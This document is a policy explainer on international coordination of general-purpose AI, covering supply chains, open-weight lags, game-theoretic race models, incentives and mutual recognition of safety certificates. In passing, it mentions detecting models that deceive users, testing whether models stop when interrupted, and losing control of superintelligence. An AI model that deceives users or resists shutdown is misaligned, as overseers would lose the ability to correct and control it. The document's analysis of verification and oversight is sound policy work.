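# Coordinating the development of general-purpose AI between countries with different interests

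## Who builds general-purpose AI, and what each party wants

General-purpose AI can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The best-known examples are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A single model can write software, translate a contract and answer a medical question. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the strongest systems, which affect people in every country. No world body sets rules for how these companies design them. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed many ways to coordinate the work, from shared safety tests to jointly owned laboratories, and have tried some of them.

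Much of the debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models with capabilities at or near the highest yet reached. The production steps a country controls determine what it can contribute to, or withhold from, an agreement about these models.

### From chip to product

The AI supply chain has more steps than most national AI strategies allow for. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides it into 137 elements, from helium to data-centre capacity. Companies from the United States and China supply elements in most or all parts of the chain, while many other countries appear in one or two. A supplier's headquarters and its operations can also be in different countries. Companies headquartered in Switzerland supply nine elements, but only one of the 137 has production or operations there. Vietnamese companies supply one element, while four have production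 or operations in Vietnam. Being home to a supplier's headquarters or its operations does not by itself give a government control.

Training and running a model takes computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. These chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *Topic Overview* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD in the United States and Huawei in China design the large majority of them, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Making the chips takes companies in several more countries. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the AI developer Anthropic, includes among them TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands, whose machines print the finest circuits. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy the most advanced of those machines, because the United States and its allies restrict their export.

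The finished chips go into data centres, most of which are American. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports similar figures from a United Nations scientific panel, which put the US share of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. The gap between single sites can be even wider. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) counts three Chinese sites among the top 60.

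Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so a developer may depend on a cloud company that also competes with it.

Data is the stage that governments control least. Developers gather text, images and code, largely from the public internet, and add material that they license, commission or generate with other models. They seldom disclose the mixture, even when they give the model away. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none that came with the full data recipe. People who hold scarce data can still set terms for its use. For example, a broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models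 for the Māori language under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them. Data also crosses borders as the output of other models. Developers call training a model on a stronger model's output distillation, and Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this to American models on a large scale.

Developers train a model by having computers adjust billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts its data well. They then run further rounds of training to reinforce the behaviour they want. In these later rounds they decide most of what outsiders care about, such as which requests the model will refuse and how far it will act without asking. The companies at or near the frontier include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu in China. Canada, France, Japan and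 the United Kingdom are middle powers in AI, meaning that they have money, talent or a key supplier but no leading frontier developer. Some of them have serious AI companies, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada.

Developers test their own models before anyone else does. In the United States, outside testing is voluntary. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and a presidential order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order expressly rules out any compulsory licence. Around the end of September, President Trump signed an agreement with AI executives under which the industry will police itself, according to Marketplace's *Circular spaghetti* (2026). In China, three of 13 leading laboratories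 had published safety test results by 2025, according to Anthropic, which competes with them.

A developer can keep a model's trained parameters, or weights, private and sell access over the internet. It can then monitor how customers use the model, and can change or withdraw it. Or the developer can publish an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. It cannot recall the weights once others have copied them. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) names Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu among the open-weight developers and reserves the term "open source" for releases that include the training data and code.

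Other people then adapt the model to their own purposes, and how freely they can do so depends on whether the developer released its weights. Customers of a closed model depend on its developer and on the developer's government. Haefner warns in *AI's biggest risk is becoming a geopolitical dependency* (2026) that too few executives ask who ultimately controls the models they choose. A recent example is the Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models, the subject of an article by Kerry that Tanner and colleagues list among their sources. Nobody can cut off an open-weight model in this way. Farmers in East Africa already diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a small model that runs on a phone without a signal. Mozilla's technology chief told Axios that cheaper models can also do routine work for up to 50 times less (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*,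 2026). But users of an open-weight model can also remove the developer's safeguards.

### How far apart the developers are

The best closed models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between them in days. It counts from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a capability index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis to the day a company published the open-weight model's weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after a Claude model had reached its score. The lag grows daily until a better open-weight model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on that date.

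Earlier releases do not show the gap closing steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came out 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days behind in July 2026. On a different index, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026.

The gap is larger in cybersecurity. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model in its cyber tests, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the preceding version, GLM-5.2, lagged by four months on narrow tasks and seven months on long simulated attacks. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for earlier open models, so the gap has narrowed on its tests.

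All these numbers describe models the public can use. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, in which case the closed developers' lead is larger than the measured one. But Anthropic observes that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models closed, so a lag measured only on open-weight models would overstate how far China is behind.

China's lag of a few months is surprising given that it has about one-seventh of American compute. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Anthropic attributes the short lag to Chinese talent, loopholes in American export controls, and distillation. The company would gain commercially from tighter controls on its rivals, so the weight it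 gives to the last two warrants some caution. The widening compute gap it describes does not yet show in the lag figures.

The lag matters more than its cause for a safety agreement, because if only the closed American developers adopt a safeguard, an open-weight model without it is likely to match the capability of their models about three to seven months later.

### What the parties want

The table is based on what the parties said and did in 2025 and 2026. Governments publish their aims more readily than their fears, so the fears listed for the United States and China are partly inferred from the measures they took.

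| Party | Wants | Fears | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Fast adoption, economic growth, secure supplies of chips and minerals, no compulsory licensing | Supply chains that others can disrupt; AI companies that limit what the government does with their products | Executive order and security memorandum of June 2026; a pro-growth statement with 34 other nations (Tanner and colleagues) |
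| China | A leading part in writing world rules; cooperation on computing, open models and security | Loss of access to foreign chips; an order that Washington sets | Its proposed World AI Cooperation Organisation, which 29 countries have signed up to found; Chinese executives' remarks on chip shortages, as Anthropic relates them |
| European Union | An independent scientific baseline for policy; rules that hold in its own market | A race to the bottom | European Commission's statement in Geneva, July 2026 |
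| Middle powers | A seat beside the leading companies, computing infrastructure, national rules that fit together | Dependence on models that a foreign government can cut off | G7 summit in France, June 2026; the fear as Haefner puts it |
| Countries without frontier developers | Skills, infrastructure, guaranteed access, influence on how others develop AI | A lasting divide between makers and users | UN consultation and dialogue, 2026 |
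| Leading laboratories | For Anthropic, a lead of 12 to 24 months for democracies and tighter chip controls | Chinese leadership; a close race in which companies skip safety work | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| Open-weight developers | Freedom to build and publish without asking permission | Bans; a few companies that own the way in to AI | Mozilla, September 2026 |
| The public | Safety, transparency, human oversight, protection of children | Harm to mental health, deepfake harassment, lost jobs | Non-government submissions to the UN; findings of its scientific panel |

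The evidence is weakest on what the public wants. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026 with all 193 member states. Companies, academics and campaign groups wrote many of them, and people who write to the UN are not representative of the world's population. The laboratories' row also relies on one company, Anthropic, which is unusually explicit about China. Other laboratories may put less weight on a national lead.

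Some of these statements look weaker beside the same party's conduct. The EU warned in Geneva against a race to the bottom the same summer it postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but holds that they go best when the United States is far ahead, a condition China has every reason to refuse. The parties also don't divide neatly into two camps. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands all joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, in June 2026, yet the EU still has a binding AI law of a kind that the United States rejects for itself.

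In the UN consultation, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, infrastructure and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. Most governments in the UN have no frontier developer at home, so a treaty that only forbids dangerous development would require little of them and bring them few benefits they could show their voters. The United States and China would bear nearly all of the burden. An agreement that also provided money, access or a say in design would benefit more governments, but the United States and China would still need to be persuaded.

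### Where national rules stop, and how far they reach

In the summer of 2026, Washington debated a ban on publishing the weights of strong models and decided against it, according to Mozilla. If the United States had forbidden companies on its territory to publish such weights, Amazon could not have released Ergo. But Moonshot, in Beijing, could still have published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher, and a hospital in Brazil or a programmer in Ohio could have downloaded it. The ban would not have changed Moonshot's decisions about how to train its models and which requests they should refuse.

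A government can also influence the same company by setting rules for a large market. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based, so Moonshot has to meet the Act's requirements for such models if it wants European customers. Training and maintaining a separate European version costs money, so a developer may prefer to build one model that meets the stricter rules and sell it everywhere. The hospital in Brazil then gets a model shaped partly by European law. Legal scholars call this the Brussels effect. A developer can avoid it by staying out of Europe if the market isn't worth the effort of complying, or by changing only the product it sells there and not the underlying model.

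### Governance innovation and seven mechanisms

In 2024, a UN advisory body counted hundreds of AI guides, frameworks and sets of principles but found no comprehensive and representative global framework (Natorski, 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). Only a few states take part continuously in the most significant efforts to govern AI. Treaties bind the states that ratify them, but companies build frontier models. National regulators can bind only the companies within their territory or market.

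A governance innovation is an institutional arrangement that treaties and national regulators do not yet provide. Examples would include a fund that pays developers in any country for a model that passes an agreed test, or a safety certificate that rival powers both accept, but not another summit declaration. Natorski cites a survey of 47 proposals for new global institutions, whose functions range from building scientific consensus to conducting joint research and distributing benefits. Many proposals take an existing body as their model, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency or the physics laboratory CERN. Natorski concludes that states decide the agenda, conduct the negotiation and carry out the result, even where companies and campaigners take part. A new arrangement therefore has to offer something to the states that could block it.

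Seven mechanisms could carry coordination of this kind:

- Common rules put the same requirements on developers in several countries, or achieve much the same through mutual recognition, an arrangement in which one jurisdiction accepts another's tests or certificates as meeting its own rules.
- Shared testing lets countries pool incident reports and the findings of independent evaluators, which are bodies outside the developer that test a model or audit the developer's safety work.
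- Limits on pace, or pacing, deliberately slow the advance of frontier capabilities without necessarily stopping it, and they need verification, meaning ways for the parties to check that the others are keeping the agreement.
- Access to chips, models and income can serve as an inducement, either through a club, a group of states that gives its members a benefit and withholds it from those who do not accept its rules, or through benefit sharing, which gives countries that do not build frontier models a share in the access, capacity or income that AI brings.
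- A joint project is a model or laboratory that several states, or states and companies, finance and govern together.
- Payment for beneficial systems rewards developers for building what societies need, for example through an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy or subsidise a product that does not yet exist if it meets a stated test.
- Forums for decision bring the parties together under agreed rules on who belongs and how they vote.

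## Why parties race even when all would gain from care, and what changes that

Under any of these mechanisms, a developer or government accepts a burden that a rival may not. Two developers may both rush even though each would prefer that everyone took care, because neither controls what the other does. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, shows when this happens and how large an incentive is needed to prevent it.

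### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, two developers compete for a prize worth 100, such as the lead in a new market. Each can be fast or careful, where being careful means testing thoroughly and holding back a model that fails. If both are careful, each gets 50. If only one is fast, it takes the prize, but there is a 30% chance of a disaster in which the prize is void and each side loses 50. If both are fast, they have equal chances of the prize and face the same 30% risk.

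If only one developer is fast, it can therefore expect 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50 = 55. Its careful rival never wins but would still suffer in a disaster, so it can expect −0.3 × 50 = −15. If both are fast, each can expect 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 50 = 20. The table gives one developer's expected payoff for each combination of choices.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | −15 |
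| Fast | 55 | 20 |

Being fast gives a higher payoff in both columns, by 5 against a careful rival and by 35 against a fast one. Both developers therefore choose to be fast and get 20 each, although they would get 50 each if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) separates two motives in such games: greed, the extra gain from exploiting a careful rival (here 5), and fear, the extra loss from staying careful when the rival does not (here 35).

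If a fund pays a reward c to every developer that an inspector verifies as careful, mutual care becomes stable once c exceeds 5, because neither developer then gains by speeding up alone. But mutual racing can remain stable too. With a reward of 15, for example, a developer that switched to care while its rival kept racing would get 0 instead of 20. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt, because each side will take care if it is sure enough that the other will. Only a reward above 35 makes care the best choice whatever the rival does.

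When the reward for care, c, is between 5 and 35, the outcome depends on how much the developers trust each other. If a developer thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, care is the better choice when p is greater than (35 − c)/30. With a reward of 15, each side must be more than two-thirds confident that the other will be careful, but with a reward of 30, it only needs to be more than one-sixth confident.

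Removing the need for trust altogether takes a reward above 35 for each developer, which would cost the fund more than 70 when both earn it. Together, the two developers gain only 60 from moving from mutual racing to mutual care. The reward could still be worth paying, because a disaster would also harm outsiders, whose losses are not in the table.

All this assumes a perfect check. If a fast developer can pass the inspection and collect the reward with probability f, the incentive to be careful shrinks to c(1 − f). When half of fast developers pass, the two thresholds double to 10 and 70. When nine in ten pass, they rise to 50 and 350. If the inspection also wrongly fails careful developers with probability g, the incentive shrinks further, to c(1 − f − g). A bigger reward also gives developers more reason to try to fool the inspector, so raising it is a poor substitute for better technical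 means of checking.

### What makes cooperation likelier

A reward changes only some of the numbers in the table. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, used the same kind of table in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) to identify five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety.

| Factor | What it means | Change in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
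| High trust | Each side is more confident that the other will cooperate | p rises |
| Shared upside | Mutual care is worth more | 50 rises |
| Low exposure | Being the only careful party costs less | −15 moves towards zero |
| Low advantage | Exploiting a careful rival brings less | 55 falls |
| Shared downside | Mutual racing is worth less | 20 falls |

Markets and laws already affect several of these numbers. Buyers who pay more for safe products increase the shared upside and reduce exposure, while fines and lawsuits reduce the advantage of cutting corners. Askell and colleagues think this is the most likely reason drug companies, which also profit from being first, do not race to the bottom on safety. They expect these forces to be weaker in AI because customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a large enough disaster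 would exceed what any company could pay in damages.

Low exposure is especially important in the worked example because fear is much larger than greed. Suppose a fund pays each developer 6 when both are careful, but pays 36 to a developer that was careful while its rival raced. Care then beats racing by 56 to 55 if the rival is careful, and by 21 to 20 if the rival races. When both are careful, the fund pays only 12 in total, because the larger payment is insurance that neither developer has to claim. The fund would need to know who had raced, and the developers would need to believe that it would pay.

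Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the five factors come from a simplified picture. Care comes in degrees, a company can underinvest in safety without meaning to break an agreement, and companies may disagree about whether one of them has broken it. They also point out that cooperation is easier when parties deal with each other repeatedly than when they choose only once, because each can later reward or retaliate for what the other did.

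### Models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race among n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e measures the enmity between teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

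If no team knows any team's skill, including its own, the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero where that would be negative. Here n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and μ is how much skill matters relative to skimping on safety. The risk rises with more teams or more enmity, and falls as skill matters more. With five teams, a μ of 2 and full enmity (e = 1), the risk is 60%. Halving the enmity cuts it to 20%.

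Less intuitively, more information about skill can increase the risk. For two teams with a μ of 2 and full enmity, the formulas give no risk when nobody knows anyone's skill, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when every team knows everyone's. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take more risk, and a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. When enmity and μ are both low, public knowledge of everyone's skill can be safer than private knowledge, but ignorance is still the safest of the three.

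These teams choose once and cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. At low risk, the firms race and cannot sustain pacing. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are stable, as in an assurance game. At high risk, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not. Faster safety progress and more patient firms also make pacing easier to sustain.

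Secrecy is harmful in this model because it makes cheating more attractive. A firm that can develop an AI model internally for some time before its rival notices can build a larger lead. The two findings on information are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn who is ahead, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms use what they observe to detect whether a rival has broken its restraint. An inspector could confirm that each laboratory has stayed within an agreed limit without publishing a ranking of their capabilities.

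*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a bleaker argument, that a catastrophe that would hit both sides cancels out of each side's calculation and so does not slow the race. In the worked example, this holds only against a fast rival. Suppose a disaster costs each side D instead of 50. A developer facing a fast rival expects to lose 0.3 × D whatever it does, so being fast is better by 35 however large D is. If the rival is careful, a developer that chose to be fast would create the risk itself, so care becomes the better choice once D exceeds about 67. The argument also relies on a second racer adding no danger. If each racer brought an independent 30% risk, two would create a 51% risk, and care would be best against any rival once D exceeded about 117.

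*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much each force behind a race matters. In its model, three laboratories choose how much of their compute to spend on research while AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to outperforming top scientists in every field. Each laboratory counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, because its rivals bear the rest, and each month of lead improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. When the laboratories race, the advance takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule sets the share of compute that all three spend on research, the advance takes 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

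If the prize no longer depended on speed, the laboratories would slow down to 55 months without any rule, and the risk would be 12%. Competition for the prize explains about 91% of the difference if its effect is calculated first, but only 39% if Gan first makes each laboratory count all the danger it causes. The starting figures of 18 months and 75% are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the model is better evidence about how the forces interact than about how large the danger is.

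Gan applies the model to the industry's September 2026 self-policing agreement with the White House, which provides for safety audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Audits might lead companies to do more safety work, but in Gan's model the companies partly offset the benefit by also doing more research. When all three laboratories must raise safety work from 5% to 25% of their compute, they also raise research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%.

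### Rewards and sanctions

A fine can be as effective as a reward. In the worked example, a fine of 6 for developing fast changes a developer's choice exactly as much as a reward of 6 for developing carefully. A fund has to keep paying rewards for as long as everyone complies, whereas a regulator never has to collect a fine if everyone obeys. But a fine requires power over the offender, and a government has little power over a laboratory in a rival country. A reward doesn't require that power, because the laboratory is free to decline it and has no reason to resist it.

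Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, found another difference. They simulated a population of developers who tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Unsafe developers advance faster than safe ones but may lose everything in a disaster. When unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, the results fall into three ranges of risk:

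- Below a risk of about 33%, unsafe development pays best for the group as well as for the individual.
- Between 33% and 78%, the group would do better with safe development, but developers drift towards unsafe development.
- Above 78%, developers choose safety without any incentive.

The simulated developers could give up some of their own speed to slow an unsafe rival or speed up a safe one. In the middle range, sanctions generally reduced unsafe development at least as much as rewards did, and they could help even when the punisher lost as much speed as the target. Rewards helped only if the recipient gained more speed than the giver lost, and they beat sanctions only when they were both large and very efficient. Rewards also created a free-rider problem, because safe developers who rewarded nobody always did better than those who gave rewards. That is a reason to finance rewards from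 a common fund instead of relying on competitors' generosity.

In the lowest range of risk, highly effective sanctions suppressed fast development that was worth its risk, while rewards did not. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows how large the risk is, and sanctions when it is clearly high. But they assume that a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk. If bystanders suffered too, speed would be best for everyone across a narrower range of risk, and the case for sanctions would be stronger.

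Incentives may also have to stay in place for cooperation to continue. Baumann had two simple learning programs play 4,000 rounds of different games while a third program gave them rewards and penalties. Mutual cooperation rose from almost nothing to about 99% in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. When Baumann then switched the third program off for another 4,000 rounds, cooperation stayed at 99.6% in the stag hunt but fell to 0.48% in the prisoner's dilemma.

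Each of these learners had a single adjustable number, so the percentages don't carry over to companies or states, but the reason for the collapse does. A temporary payment can move parties from mutual racing to mutual care if distrust is all that holds them back. But if a party would still gain by exploiting a careful rival after the payments stop, as in the worked example, they will go back to racing. To prevent that, the funder would have to keep paying or use the time to make a lasting change, such as reducing the disadvantage of being careful.

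The third program also found a sequence that needed few incentives. It rewarded cooperation while cooperation was rare, then switched to penalizing defection once defection was rare, so it had fewer and fewer rewards or penalties to hand out.

### Goods that need everyone and goods that need one supplier

This section has so far treated care as a single choice, but safety includes very different kinds of goods. Containing a dangerous model is what economists call a weakest-link good, because the least careful participant determines how well everyone is protected. If nine laboratories guard such a model and a tenth publishes the weights of an equivalent one, everyone is exposed. If each of ten laboratories has a 95% chance of keeping its model contained, and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is only about 60%, and perfect containment at one of them would raise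 it only to about 63%.

A new safety method, such as a reliable way to detect whether a model is deceiving its users, is a best-shot good. One strong supplier is enough, because everyone can use the method once it is published. But suppose a method costs 60 to develop and is worth 40 to each of four countries. It is worth 160 to them together, but no country would pay for it alone, and each may wait for another to act.

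Weakest-link goods call for mechanisms that reach the least willing and least able participants. A club can withhold chips or market access from those who refuse to join, and richer members can pay for security at laboratories that cannot afford it. An agreement limited to the willing achieves less. Gan makes a milder assumption than a strict weakest link, namely that the risk of catastrophe adds up across laboratories. Even so, if one of the three laboratories slowed to the coordinated pace and the other two kept racing, the risk under Gan's equations would be about 61%, down from 75%. Gan finds that the rivals of a very restrained laboratory slow down somewhat, but one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

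Coordination on a best-shot good can start with a few countries. They can share the cost of a laboratory or promise to buy the result through an advance market commitment, and a country that refuses to join cannot stop them. A treaty obliging every country to do its own safety research would waste money on duplicate work.

One laboratory can invent a safety method, but the method protects people only from models whose developers use it. Better methods can also encourage laboratories to move faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept their pace. Because they speed up, the risk falls only to 66%.

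### What the simple models leave out

Real races have more than two entrants, which makes them more dangerous in most models. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four. This assumes that an extra laboratory adds no danger if all laboratories move at the same given pace. If each laboratory instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, each may slow down as the number grows, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams can mean less danger when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. A drawback of reducing the number of competitors is that it protects the profits and power of those that remain.

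States may have different goals from firms. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The outcome depends mainly on how far one state is ahead of the other and how bad they think losing control of such a system would be. If they fear it enough, both pause. If they fear it less and are nearly level, both race. In between, they may face an assurance game, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up. This last outcome cannot arise in the worked example, where the players are equals. An agreement to prevent it would need unequal terms, because the leader would pause anyway and only the laggard would need an inducement.

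A state may also fear a rival's victory in itself. If each side in the worked example lost a further 40 whenever its rival won the race outright, the reward needed to make care the best choice in every case would rise from 35 to 49. Money may not be the right way to address that fear. A payment that persuades an American laboratory may also fail to persuade the US government, which wants fast adoption.

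Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see superintelligence as dangerous. They rely largely on open letters and opinion polls, which are weak evidence of what governments would give up to avoid the danger. Two of the seven co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a pause.

Disagreement about the size of the risk may be the hardest problem. If a developer in the worked example believes that the chance of disaster is r, it needs a reward above 50 − 150r to stay careful when its rival is careful. It needs more than 5 if it believes the risk is 30%, more than 35 if it believes the risk is 10%, and nothing if it believes the risk is 40%. A single reward therefore gives the more worried developer more than it needs and may be too small to persuade the more confident one. Shared evidence that the risk is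 high could change behaviour without any reward, but evidence that it is low would make an agreement harder to maintain.

People may not weigh risk this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices raised a participant's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum that differed between groups. Participants with a maximum of 90% behaved no more safely than those with a maximum of 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. They were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had chosen it, and when they were behind. The researchers looked for these last two patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing,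 so they need confirming in a new experiment.

### Whether there is a race at all

Some researchers think the race framing is mistaken. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, object that existing race models concentrate on winner-takes-all contests, whereas open and proprietary AI systems already coexist and serve different customers. The race models also leave out users, whose distrust can slow the adoption of a careless developer's product. Askell and colleagues note that companies entering a market late often do better than the pioneers, and that AI development may have no finishing line. Developers would have little reason to cut corners if they gained little by being first.

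Another objection is that talk of a race can create one. Han and colleagues warned in 2020 that belief in a race could lead developers to cut corners whether or not the race was real. Askell and colleagues add that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can make them behave that way. This is a serious concern in an assurance game, where a party that expects its rival to race will race too.

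Defenders of the framing reply that the rivals are real. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposed a ban on superintelligence by pointing to Alibaba. Alibaba's chief executive had announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. Leading Chinese open-weight models are only a few months behind the best American ones, and most of the theoretical models of racing predict that it is most dangerous between close competitors. If parties do gain by exploiting a careful rival, describing the situation in more hopeful language will not change the result.

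The race is a prisoner's dilemma if a developer that was sure of its rival's care would still want to speed up, and an assurance game if it would not. No one has measured which is true of the actual laboratories or governments, but a modest reward for verified care is useful in either case. If the parties are only afraid of each other, the reward means they need less trust to choose care. If they are also tempted to cheat, a reward larger than the gain from cheating turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, where building trust is worthwhile.

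## Common rules and the recognition of each other's certificates

A fund that rewards careful developers and a regulator that fines careless ones both need a definition of care and a way to tell who meets it. Governments already agree on many broad principles, for example that people should be able to shut an AI system down, but most agreements so far go no further. For a company to sell a model in several countries based on one assessment, governments have to turn these principles into technical standards, test models against them, certify those that pass and accept each other's certificates.

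### From a principle to an accepted certificate

Nobody disputes the principle that AI systems should be able to be shut down, but to write a standard for it, engineers have to decide how many seconds a shutdown may take and whether it must reach copies that customers run on other companies' servers. Interests diverge over these details because a closed developer could easily meet a strict standard, while an open-weight developer cannot switch off copies that others have downloaded. For the open-weight developer, the same standard would amount to a ban on its business.

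Countries can also define a safe model differently. China's 2024 security requirements for generative AI services include tests for content that violates "core socialist values". Chinese regulators would not drop these tests, even though European regulators would not run them. Who helps write the standards also matters. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, call for wider access to standards bodies, especially for low- and middle-income countries, so that the standards fit those countries' needs too.

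An evaluator could test shutdown by interrupting a model during 1,000 long tasks and counting how often it stops in time. If it stops every time, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.3%. A model that people use 100 million times a day could still fail up to 300,000 times a day at that rate, and this estimate holds only for tasks like those in the test. The testing methods are also new. The international network of government testing institutes completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

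A certificate describes the version that the evaluator tested, but developers update their models often and customers adapt them further. A release certificate may also come too late. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that risks now emerge earlier, while a laboratory is still developing a model. A laboratory that uses a dangerous model only internally never has to apply for a release certificate.

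To accept a foreign certificate, a government has to trust that the foreign evaluator is competent and not lenient towards a national champion. *Interoperability in AI Governance* (Onikepe, 2024) describes an expert workshop at Oxford that proposed mutual recognition of certification between national AI safety institutes. But the institutes have different powers. The British one advises the government, while the European one is part of a regulator. Britain and Canada have come closer to mutual recognition than most countries. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they promise to share information, work on technical standards and explore coordinated evaluations, all of which would make recognition easier later.

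Recognition has been slow even in industries with long experience of testing. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but the US regulator did not accept the inspectorates of all EU member states until 2019. Each side still decides for itself which medicines to approve.

### One model in three markets

Suppose a Canadian developer wants to release a model called Heron in the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom, and each requires a certificate first. None of them requires one today, and the figures here are invented. For each certificate, Heron first undergoes a core assessment of dangerous capabilities and shutdown, which takes eight weeks and costs $4 million. A local assessment then tests how it handles local languages and law, which takes two weeks and costs $1 million.

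Mutual recognition lets one core assessment serve all three markets, so the developer pays for one core and three local assessments instead of three of each. The saving grows if the evaluators find a flaw. If they find, for example, that Heron can help with a kind of cyberattack, and the developer retrains it, the new version needs a new core assessment in every jurisdiction that does its own.

| | Without recognition | With recognition |
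|---|---|---|
| No flaw found | $15 million | $7 million |
| Flaw found, core assessment repeated | $27 million | $11 million |

Recognition saves more money than time. If the three regulators work in parallel and none finds a flaw, Heron needs ten weeks with or without recognition. The developer saves time only if the regulators would otherwise have worked one after another, which would take 30 weeks.

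The drawback of mutual recognition is that fewer people look for flaws. If each team independently has a 70% chance of finding a particular flaw, there is a 97% chance that at least one of three teams will find it. The problem is worse if the developer can choose its evaluator, because it can pick the one least likely to find anything.

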